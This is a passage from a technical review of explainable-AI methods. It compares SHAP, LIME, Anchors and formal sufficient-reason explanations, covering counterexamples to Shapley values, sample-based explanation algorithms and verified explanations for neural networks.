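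In an attack on LIME using the compas data with two invented features, LIME never ranked race among the top three. The Holler–Packel index, which orders features exactly as FFA does, ranked race first for 84.5 per cent of the defendants, and the responsibility index for 92.1 per cent. In a separate attack on SHAP, race came first for 41.6 per cent of the defendants with SHAP, 86.7 per cent with Holler–Packel and 94.6 per cent with responsibility. Features tied for first place each count as first in these percentages. These results are better evidence for scores based on sufficient reasons than agreement with FFA would be, since they don't depend on FFA being right. But the model was built to exploit a weakness of LIME and SHAP, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how the scores would differ on ordinary models.

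### FFA as ground truth in later work

Other researchers have since adopted FFA as a standard. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples*, an anonymous draft under review, trained small neural networks with two hidden layers of ten units and used weighted FFA as the ground truth. It compared LIME and SHAP with FFA only on how they rank features, on the grounds that their scores are not on the same scale as FFA's. The same objection applies to the error measure in the 2023 study.

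The draft reports Spearman correlations, which measure agreement between rankings on a scale from −1 to 1 and are usually further from zero than Kendall's tau.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Average FFA of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.493 | 0.588 | 0.727 |
| Glass | 0.164 | 0.355 | 0.563 |
| Leaf | 0.200 | 0.374 | 0.817 |
| Parkinsons | 0.482 | 0.592 | 0.907 |
| Wine | 0.586 | 0.525 | 0.852 |
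| Synthetic | 0.529 | 0.634 | 0.746 |

Every correlation for LIME and SHAP is positive, and several exceed 0.5, whereas the 2023 study found almost no rank agreement on tabular data. The models, datasets and rank measures all differ, so we cannot tell from the two experiments which difference matters most. The last column compares the average weighted FFA scores of a group of similar inputs with each member's scores. The draft's own method, which computes one set of reasons for the whole group, also beats LIME and SHAP on every dataset. Both formal methods have an advantage here because, unlike LIME and SHAP, they estimate the quantity used as the ground truth.

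## Whether SHAP gives weight to irrelevant features

SHAP can give weight to a feature that occurs in no sufficient reason. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, set out to measure how well the SHAP software approximates Shapley values but ended up criticising the Shapley values themselves.

Their test uses models small enough to write out as a complete table of inputs and outputs. For each input, they compute every feature's Shapley value from the table, weighting all combinations of feature values equally. They also work out which features are relevant, and then look for three kinds of failure:

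- an irrelevant feature has a score other than zero
- a relevant feature has a score of zero
- an irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring plus and minus signs

The Shapley values are exact, so sampling error cannot cause any of these failures.

### An irrelevant feature with the largest score

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four features, each either 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. Otherwise it outputs 0.

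| x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Output if x₁ = 0 | Output if x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The input to explain has all four features equal to 0, and its output is 0. Changing x₂, x₃ or x₄ alone changes the output to 1, so every sufficient set must contain all three. Those three are also enough, because the top row of the table has an output of 0 for both values of x₁. The only sufficient reason is therefore x₂ = x₃ = x₄ = 0, and x₁ is irrelevant.

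The next table applies the Shapley formula to x₁ and x₂. Each weight is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly the listed features come before the feature being added.

| New feature | Already revealed | Average before | Average after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | none | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| x₁ | one other (3 sets) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 each |
| x₁ | two others (3 sets) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 each |
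| x₁ | all three others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| x₂ | none | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| x₂ | x₁ | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| x₂ | x₃ or x₄ (2 sets) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/12 each |
| x₂ | x₁ and either x₃ or x₄ (2 sets) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/12 each |
| x₂ | x₃ and x₄ | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
| x₂ | all three others | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/4 |

Multiplying each change by its weight and adding the results gives 11/64, or about 0.172, for x₁ and −23/192, or about −0.120, for x₂. Features x₃ and x₄ have the same score as x₂ because the model treats the three alike. The irrelevant feature, x₁, therefore has the largest score. The four scores add up to −3/16, the output for this input (0) minus the average output over all inputs (3/16).

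### How often the failures occur

Marques-Silva and Huang tested all 65,536 possible functions of four yes/no features, except the two whose output never changes, on all 16 possible inputs.

| Failure | Functions with at least one case | Upper limit on the share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| Irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
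| Relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| Irrelevant feature outranks all others | 1.90% | 0.2% |

The percentages of functions make the failures look more common than they are, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. The last column divides the number of cases by the number of inputs, which gives an upper limit on the share of inputs affected because one input can contain several cases.

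Most of these functions follow no simple rule, so they may be weak evidence about trained models. Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six benchmark datasets with six to ten yes/no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 3.1 to 59.4 per cent of inputs, depending on the dataset, and for more than half of inputs on three datasets. On the xd6 dataset, at least two of the top three features were irrelevant for 25.8 per cent of inputs. No relevant feature scored exactly zero on any of the six datasets.

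The same trees show how much error the SHAP software adds. The researchers gave SHAP uniformly drawn inputs so that it would estimate the values they had computed exactly. SHAP put the features in the correct order for only 113 of 3,200 inputs, or 3.5 per cent. This is a strict standard, since ten features form 45 pairs and a single reversed pair counts as a failure, but allowing two reversed pairs raises the share to only 15.4 per cent.

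Later in 2023, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examined decision trees that other people had published. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to a tree for diagnosing meningitis, and for 82 of the 486 possible inputs to a textbook tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. These figures count every combination of feature values once, however rare among real patients or fruit. On five decision diagrams, which resemble trees but let branches rejoin, the share ranged from 11.5 to 33.3 per cent of the tested inputs.

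One input to the meningitis tree describes a patient over five who has no petechiae (a rash of small spots). The tree puts this patient in the class that petechiae alone would guarantee. One sufficient reason for this classification combines the patient's age with the answer about vomiting, and the other combines age with the area where the patient lives. The absence of petechiae is in neither, but its SHAP score is −0.143, while vomiting and area score only 0.045 each.

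### Why an average can mislead

In game theory, the characteristic function is the rule that gives each set of features its value in the Shapley formula. SHAP uses the model's average output as this value, and that average can change without bringing the prediction any closer to being guaranteed. In the four-feature model, revealing that x₁ is 0 excludes eight inputs whose output is 0. This doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, but x₂, x₃ and x₄ must still be added to make the set of revealed features sufficient.

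*The Explanation Game* shows how large the gap can become, using a model with two yes/no features. The model's numerical output depends on a constant α, which can be any number except zero.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Output if α = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6α | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2α | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), x₁ is a sufficient reason by itself and x₂ is irrelevant, yet x₁ has a Shapley value of 0 and x₂ has a value of α. If α is positive, revealing x₁ first raises the average output from 1 − α to 1, and revealing it second lowers the average from 1 + α to 1, so the two changes cancel. Increasing α can make the score of x₂ as large as one likes, although α affects only the outputs where x₁ is 0.

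SHAP can also give weight to an irrelevant feature when the model's output varies continuously rather than jumping between a few values. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a continuous function of two real-valued features where this happens. Fixing the first feature keeps the output constant, but that feature scores zero and the irrelevant one has the only nonzero score.

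Using a fixed reference point instead of an average does not prevent the problem either. Létoffé and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if x₁ is 1, and 2x₂ otherwise. For the input (1, 1) and the reference point (0, 0), x₁ again scores 0 and x₂ scores 1.

Models with more than two classes raise a further difficulty. SHAP averages the model's outputs, so each class needs a number, and if the numbers are only labels, renumbering the classes changes the scores. Létoffé and colleagues' simplest remedy is to replace the model's output with 1 if the prediction matches the one for the explained input and 0 otherwise. They ran SHAP with and without this change on six small decision trees from earlier counterexamples. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 inputs, and the modified version did so for none.

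This remedy cannot fix the four-feature model. The model's output is already 0 or 1, so the remedy only swaps the two values and reverses the signs of the scores. The irrelevant feature still has the score with the largest magnitude.

### Scoring a set by whether it is sufficient

The more thorough fix gives a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it is not, as in the loan example. A feature then gets credit only in the orders where adding it makes an insufficient set sufficient. In the four-feature model, x₂, x₃ and x₄ score 1/3 each and x₁ scores 0. In the model with the constant α, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0, whatever α is.

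Létoffé and colleagues proved that these corrected scores are zero for irrelevant features and for no others. If a feature completes a sufficient set, the set is not sufficient without it, so any sufficient reason within the set must include the feature, which makes it relevant. Conversely, a relevant feature belongs to some sufficient reason, and it completes that reason whenever the other members come first in the order. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so no negative change can cancel this credit.

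The researchers also proved that contrastive explanations lead to the same Shapley value for every feature. For these explanations, a set has the value 1 if changing only its features can change the prediction.

The repair makes exact scores harder to compute. For a class of logical circuits that can represent the decision trees in the 2023 experiments, a program can compute ordinary Shapley values in polynomial time if all inputs are equally likely. Computing the corrected scores for the same class is NP-hard. Huang and Marques-Silva predicted this difficulty in their first paper. Any score that is zero only for irrelevant features reveals which features are relevant, and deciding relevance is NP-complete for these circuits.

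### Comparing SHAP with nuSHAP

*The Explanation Game*, from 2025, presents a program called nuSHAP that estimates the corrected scores for larger models. Its method amounts to the following steps:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Fix them one at a time at their values in the input until they form a sufficient set.
3. Give one point to the feature that completed the set.
4. Repeat with new orders, and divide each feature's points by the number of orders.

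In the experiments, the researchers chose settings meant to keep an estimate within 0.0015 of the true value with at least 98.5 per cent probability.

Proving sufficiency so many times would take too long for a complex model, so nuSHAP treats a set as sufficient if every sampled input that matches it has the same prediction. The margin of error therefore applies to scores calculated from the sample, not to scores for the whole input space. If the sample lacks the inputs that make a feature relevant, nuSHAP gives that feature a score of zero.

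The researchers compared the two programs on 50 inputs from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 MNIST images of handwritten digits. They recorded the inputs that SHAP sampled and gave the same ones to nuSHAP. They measured the rank-biased overlap of the two programs' top five features, with half of the weight on first place. Identical lists score 0.97 at this setting, or 0.94 on iris, which has only four features.

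Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva report the results in their 2026 overview. The researchers ranked SHAP's scores both with and without their signs, so the table gives two averages for each dataset. The last column gives the average overlap of two random orders, calculated from the number of features.

| Dataset (features) | Model | Average overlap | Random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (14) | Logistic regression | 0.37, 0.31 | 0.13 |
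| Corral (6) | Logistic regression | 0.53, 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Iris (4) | Decision tree | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Mux6 (6) | Decision tree | 0.70, 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Connect-4 (42) | Nearest neighbours | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Spambase (57) | Nearest neighbours | 0.41, 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Spectf (44) | Nearest neighbours | 0.20, 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Clean1 (166) | Boosted trees | 0.12, 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Coil2000 (85) | Boosted trees | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.02 |
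| DNA (180) | Boosted trees | 0.17, 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST (784) | Neural network | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00 |

The overview concludes that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two programs' results. This is true of MNIST, where the overlap did not exceed 0.06 for any image. But on the other ten datasets, the average overlap was higher than for random orders, and on iris it was close to the maximum. The overlap also varied widely within datasets. On adult, for example, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.96.

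On most of the larger datasets, the two lists still have quite different features at the top. This does not show that SHAP's list is wrong, because the programs estimate different quantities and would often disagree even if neither made any errors.

nuSHAP is fast enough to use, averaging between 1.5 and 49 seconds per input. SHAP took from less than a tenth of a second to 281 seconds.

### Error or a different question

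Critics of these papers have objected that Shapley values and relevance may measure different things, so a disagreement between them is not a fault in either. The four-feature model supports this objection. The score of x₁ is positive because learning that x₁ is 0 raises the average output, which counts against the prediction of 0. If x₁ were 1, the output would be 0 whatever the other features were. x₁ therefore matters to someone who wants to know how secure the prediction is, although no sufficient reason contains it.

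The absence of petechiae similarly counts against the class that the tree gives the patient, but the prediction holds in spite of it. A list of sufficient reasons leaves this out, and so do the corrected scores, which are never negative. The corrected scores also always add up to 1, so they cannot show how far the output is from the average.

Marques-Silva and Huang reject the appeal to signs. They argue that x₁ plays no part either in setting the output to 0 or in changing it, and they show that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one with the same sign. This happened in 11.65 per cent of the four-feature functions, but it accounted for only 11,776 of the 105,184 recorded cases of outranking. In the other cases, roughly nine out of ten, the two features had opposite signs or the relevant one scored zero, so signs explain most of the outranking in this experiment.

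Huang and Marques-Silva also reply that changing a prediction never requires changing an irrelevant feature. They prove that if a set of changes produces a different prediction and includes an irrelevant feature, a smaller set without that feature can also do so. This is correct, but it is hardly independent evidence, because the smallest such sets are contrastive explanations, and a feature is relevant exactly when it occurs in one of them. An irrelevant feature can still affect the output. In the four-feature model, changing x₂ to 1 changes the output to 1, and then changing the irrelevant feature x₁ to 1 changes it back to 0.

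A score of zero for a relevant feature is harder to defend. Huang and Marques-Silva quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who helped introduce Shapley values to machine learning and promised in a 2010 paper that any effect of the features on the output "will be reflected in the generated contributions". In the model with α = 1/4, changing x₁ from 1 to 0 changes the output for the explained input from 1 to 3/2, yet x₁ scores zero. One can see this without referring to sufficient reasons. A zero may mean that a feature has no effect or that its effects in opposite directions cancel out.

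The 2010 paper also said that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that it did not formally define "influence". The statement is true if "no influence" means that the feature cannot change the output for any input, but false if it means that the feature is irrelevant.

They also argue that a theory with even one counterexample is unsound. Their counterexamples refute the idea that Shapley values reliably separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, but not the claim that the scores divide the difference between the model's output and its average, which holds in every example.

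A recent paper quoted in the 2026 overview acknowledges the criticism but defends SHAP by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness", its role in discoveries published in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and the quoted defence does not address the counterexamples. They want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. How much would change depends on how each study used the scores. Researchers who took a high score to mean that a feature helped guarantee a prediction need to check this separately. The argument about relevance does not affect studies that used the scores to describe average effects on the output, although SHAP's estimation error still has to be considered.

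## Formal references for models too large to encode

Most comparisons so far involve tree ensembles, rule lists, small neural networks or functions of a few features. These models are small for two reasons. First, someone has to translate the model into logic, which is hard for some kinds of model and impossible for an outsider if the owner keeps the internals secret. Second, a reasoner has to solve a problem that can take exponential time, and the deletion algorithm repeats this for every feature, so an image of 28 × 28 pixels needs 784 queries.

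According to *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022), one early formal method for neural networks handled a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons that told two handwritten digits apart. The binarized networks in the model-counting study had about 25 units per layer. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) explains networks with up to about 230,000 activation units and 17 million parameters. Other researchers have applied a version of Anchors to the language model Llama 3 8B, which has more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest of those networks.

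To go beyond the smallest models, researchers have weakened the standard. Some check an explanation only on a finite sample of inputs, while others check it on every input within a small distance of the one they are explaining.

### Sufficient reasons for a sample

Suppose we run a model on a set T of inputs and record its predictions. A set S of features is sufficient for the sample if

for every x in T: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

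This is the usual definition with T in place of the whole input space. Cooper and Amgoud's method finds a minimal set of this kind in about mn² steps for m inputs and n features. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025), reduced the number of steps to about mn. For the adult data, with 5,579 distinct inputs and 12 features, their method takes roughly 67,000 steps instead of 800,000.

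Their algorithm replaces the reasoner with simple counting:

1. For each sampled input with a different prediction, list the features on which it differs from the explained input.
2. Start with all features in the explanation, and count how many of them each list contains.
3. Remove one feature, and subtract one from the count of every list that contains it.
4. If a count reaches zero, the corresponding input satisfies the explanation but contradicts it. Put the feature back and restore the counts.
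5. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

Marques-Silva and colleagues give an example with four yes/no features and a sample of seven of the 16 possible inputs. The explained input is (1, 1, 1, 1), whose prediction is 1. For four of the sampled inputs the prediction is 0, and these differ from the explained input on the features {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2} and {1, 4}. If the algorithm tries to remove the features in numerical order, it returns x₂ and x₄. If it leaves x₁ until last, it returns x₁ alone.

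Finding a smallest reason means choosing the fewest features such that every list contains at least one of them. This is the set-covering problem, and deciding whether k features are enough is NP-complete. Sampling removes the need to reason about the model, but it doesn't make choosing the features easier.

Marques-Silva and colleagues tested their algorithms on 30 datasets with 10 to 250 features and 1,000 to over a million rows. Finding one reason took at most 71 seconds, and finding a smallest one with a MaxSAT solver took at most 67. Both times exclude an earlier step, listing all the contrastive explanations for the sample, which took more than 250 seconds on seven datasets and almost nine hours on the slowest. The experiment measures only speed, because the researchers explained the class labels in the datasets instead of a trained model's predictions and did not run Anchors, LIME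 or SHAP.

### What a sample can prove

In the four-feature example, both reasons pass on the sample, but only x₂ = 1 and x₄ = 1 together are sufficient over the whole input space. The model predicts 1 for all four inputs that satisfy this reason. It predicts 0 for three of the eight inputs in which x₁ = 1, but none of those three are in the sample. The sample even seems to favour x₁ = 1, the insufficient reason, because three sampled inputs satisfy it and only the explained input satisfies the sufficient one.

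A sample of inputs can prove an explanation incorrect, because a counterexample in the sample is also a counterexample in the input space. It can prove an explanation correct only if it includes every input that satisfies the explanation. A study that grades heuristic explanations on a sample may therefore underestimate how many are incorrect over the whole input space.

If the inputs are random, a clean sample does limit how often the explanation can fail. Suppose it fails for a share e of the inputs that satisfy it. The probability that N random inputs of this kind reveal no exception is (1 − e)ᴺ. With e = 3/8, as for x₁ = 1, two random inputs would miss the problem 39 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no higher than e, one needs

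N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

inputs without an exception. This comes to 299 inputs for an error rate of 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. Estimating an unknown precision to within 0.01 took 18,445 runs in the earlier calculation. The number is much lower here because the formula applies only when there are no exceptions at all.

The figure of 299 assumes that someone chose the explanation before drawing the inputs. An algorithm that searches the sample for a set without exceptions may find one that passes by luck. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets, and a simple way to allow for all of them is to require

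2ⁿ × (1 − qe)ᵐ ≤ 0.05,

where m is the size of the whole sample and q is the explanation's coverage. For 12 features, a coverage of 3 per cent and an error rate of 1 per cent, the sample needs about 37,700 inputs. It is cheaper to find the explanation on one sample and then check it on 299 fresh inputs that satisfy it. Either way, the bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the inputs.

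### Anchors against sample-based reasons

*Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) presents CovAXp, a program that searches for short sample-based reasons but doesn't guarantee the shortest. It gives priority to features that exclude many sampled inputs with a different prediction. It also gives a smaller bonus, of at most one point, to features whose values are common among inputs with the same prediction. CovAXp adds features one at a time, rejects any that would make an earlier choice unnecessary, and backtracks when it reaches a dead end.

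The researchers trained random forests on 35 datasets with 5 to 1,617 features and explained ten predictions from each. The sample had up to 10,000 training rows. Anchors or GreedyCF, another heuristic search, ran out of time or memory on 28 of the 350 inputs, so the table covers the other 322. In the table, "one pass" is the counting algorithm, and "smallest" uses a SAT solver to find a shortest reason.

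| Method | Mean number of features | Highest number | Mean time (s) | Longest time (s) | Mean precision | Same-prediction inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 4.16 | 54 | 62.0 | 600 | 0.97 | 26% |
| GreedyCF | 4.54 | 33 | 19.6 | 600 | 1.00 | 8% |
| One pass | 3.44 | 11 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 1.00 | 5% |
| CovAXp | 2.48 | 7 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Smallest | 2.36 | 6 | 1.36 | 216 | 1.00 | 10% |

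The Anchors rule had at least one exception in the sample for 256 inputs, about four in five. Its average precision was still 0.97, so the exceptions were usually rare. Among inputs with the same prediction, Anchors also covered twice as many as CovAXp did.

The perfect precision of the other four methods is expected, because they built their explanations from the same rows that Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues used to measure it. Anchors generated its own samples instead. The researchers did not test the sample-based reasons on new rows, which would show how many still hold. They also did not compare CovAXp with LIME or SHAP.

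Users can also set CovAXp to stop once it has excluded a chosen share of the inputs whose prediction differs from the one being explained. At 96 per cent, the average for Anchors, CovAXp's explanations were shorter than Anchors' on 30 of 34 datasets. But a rule that excludes this share can still have low precision. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sampled inputs have a different prediction. A rule that excludes 96 per cent of them still covers 36, and if it covers only 24 inputs with the same prediction, its precision is 40 per cent.

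### Neural networks within a set distance

VeriX keeps the proof but limits how far the free features can move. For an input with numerical features, such as the brightness of pixels, a set S is sufficient within distance ε if

for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, and |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for every other i, then κ(x) = c.

The program runs the deletion algorithm with a neural network verifier as the reasoner. It first tests the pixels that seem to affect the network's confidence least, which tends to leave a smaller explanation. Wu and colleagues compared its results with those of Anchors and LIME on handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB). They set ε to 5 per cent of the brightness range for digits and 0.5 per cent for traffic signs.

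| Tool | Digits: pixels | Digits: seconds | Signs: pixels | Signs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 180.6 | 174.8 | 357.0 | 853.9 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13.5 | 557.7 | 26.2 |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9.0 | 452.9 | 7.9 |

VeriX produced the smallest explanations and took the longest. Its explanations were smaller than those from Anchors partly because Anchors divides images into segments and selects whole segments, so a single choice can add many pixels.

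The size of the explanation also depends on ε. For one image of a zero, changing any or all of the pixels by up to 1 per cent cannot alter the prediction, so the explanation at that ε is empty. The explanation grows as ε increases, and at 100 per cent the definition becomes the ordinary one, in which free pixels can take any value. An explanation from VeriX may therefore be smaller simply because it has to withstand smaller changes.

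Wu and colleagues also pasted the pixels of each Anchors explanation onto other images from the same dataset. With ten backgrounds, 85 per cent of the digit explanations and 72 per cent of the traffic-sign explanations preserved the prediction every time. With 1,000 backgrounds, the shares fell to 37 and 15 per cent. The paper's table also lists VeriX at 100 per cent, but that figure comes from the proof, which covers much smaller changes. A new background can turn a black pixel white, but the VeriX proof for digits only covers brightening it to 5 per cent. The definition of a VeriX explanation doesn't guarantee that it would preserve the prediction on a new background.

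Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* by testing heuristic explanations under the same kind of limited change. They tested Anchors and SIS, another heuristic method that looks for sufficient sets. The table gives the share of explanations that were sufficient within the allowed distance, for 100 images per dataset, with the average time in brackets. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of objects such as cars and cats.

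| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25% (0.6 s) | 3% (1.2 s) | 17% (0.1 s) |
| SIS | 22% (323 s) | 0% (554 s) | 6% (95 s) |
| Verified, full network | 100% (208 s) | 100% (1,838 s) | 100% (23,504 s) |
| Verified, reduced network | 100% (122 s) | 100% (1,181 s) | 100% (10,235 s) |

On every dataset, at least three quarters of the heuristic explanations failed, even though the free pixels could change only by a limited amount. Any counterexample within that limit is also a counterexample in the whole input space, so a test without the limit would be harder to pass. Some of the failures may be less serious than they sound, because a counterexample can be a pattern of tiny changes that no camera would produce. A verifier using approximate bounds can also fail to prove that a sufficient set is sufficient.

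The last row shows Bassan and colleagues' own method, which first merges neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range for each class that is guaranteed to contain the original network's score. If the predicted class scores highest even in the worst case, the explanation is also sufficient for the original network. If not, the program checks whether the apparent counterexample also changes the original network's prediction. When it doesn't, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The method cut the average time by 36 to 56 per cent, but explaining a traffic sign still took almost three hours, compared with a fraction of a second for Anchors.

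### How far verification tools reach

The running time depends heavily on the number of pixels. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) points out that VeriX runs one verification query per feature, and found that its running time grew only moderately with the number of layers. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe VeriX+, a successor that saves queries by testing pixels in groups. If a group can vary without changing the prediction, VeriX+ drops it at once. Otherwise, it splits the group in half. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the average time fell from 439 to 42 seconds.

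VeriX+ also changed the order in which it tests pixels. With the same convolutional network for traffic signs and the same ε, this reduced the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356. Searching for the smallest explanation takes too much computation for such networks, so nobody knows how much shorter the explanations could be. A heuristic explanation can be longer than one of these references and still contain no unnecessary pixels.

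*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster kind of proof. It calculates an upper bound on how far each rival class could get ahead, and divides this bound into a worst-case contribution from each pixel. It can then free many pixels at once, as long as their combined contributions cannot put a rival in front. For the convolutional traffic-sign network, its explanations averaged 322 features and took 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 features and 185 seconds for VeriX+. For a fully connected network on the same data, FAME's explanations were longer than VeriX+'s, with 333 features against 313. The bounds can overestimate a rival's lead, so an explanation can keep features that an exact verifier would remove.

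Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a residual network, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The network was a compact version from a verification competition, trained to resist small changes to its inputs. Such training shortens explanations; in the VeriX+ experiments, the average for correctly classified digits fell from 177 pixels to 128. The largest networks in these studies may therefore be easier to explain than ordinary networks of the same size.

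De Palma and colleagues measured running times near the current limit with FaVeX, their program that reuses work from earlier queries. On MNIST, it took an average of 21 seconds for a network with 20 activation units and 48 seconds for one with 100. It took an average of ten minutes for a three-layer convolutional network and 74 minutes for the seven-layer network with 17 million parameters. However, ε also differed between the networks, and the 74-minute average covers only three images.

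For the seven-layer network, many queries reached the 60-second time limit without an answer. Under the usual definition, a pixel stays in the explanation if the verifier can't decide. The average explanation had 452 of the 784 pixels and took four hours to compute, and the verifier found no counterexample for any of those pixels. De Palma and colleagues instead let undecided pixels vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. Their explanations took 74 minutes to compute and had 457 pixels on average. The verifier found a counterexample for 207 of these pixels and could not decide about the other 249 or so.

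Such an explanation still guarantees the prediction within the set distance, but it may be far from minimal. A heuristic explanation that leaves out some of the undecided pixels could also be sufficient, so its overlap with the reference is weak evidence of whether it is correct.
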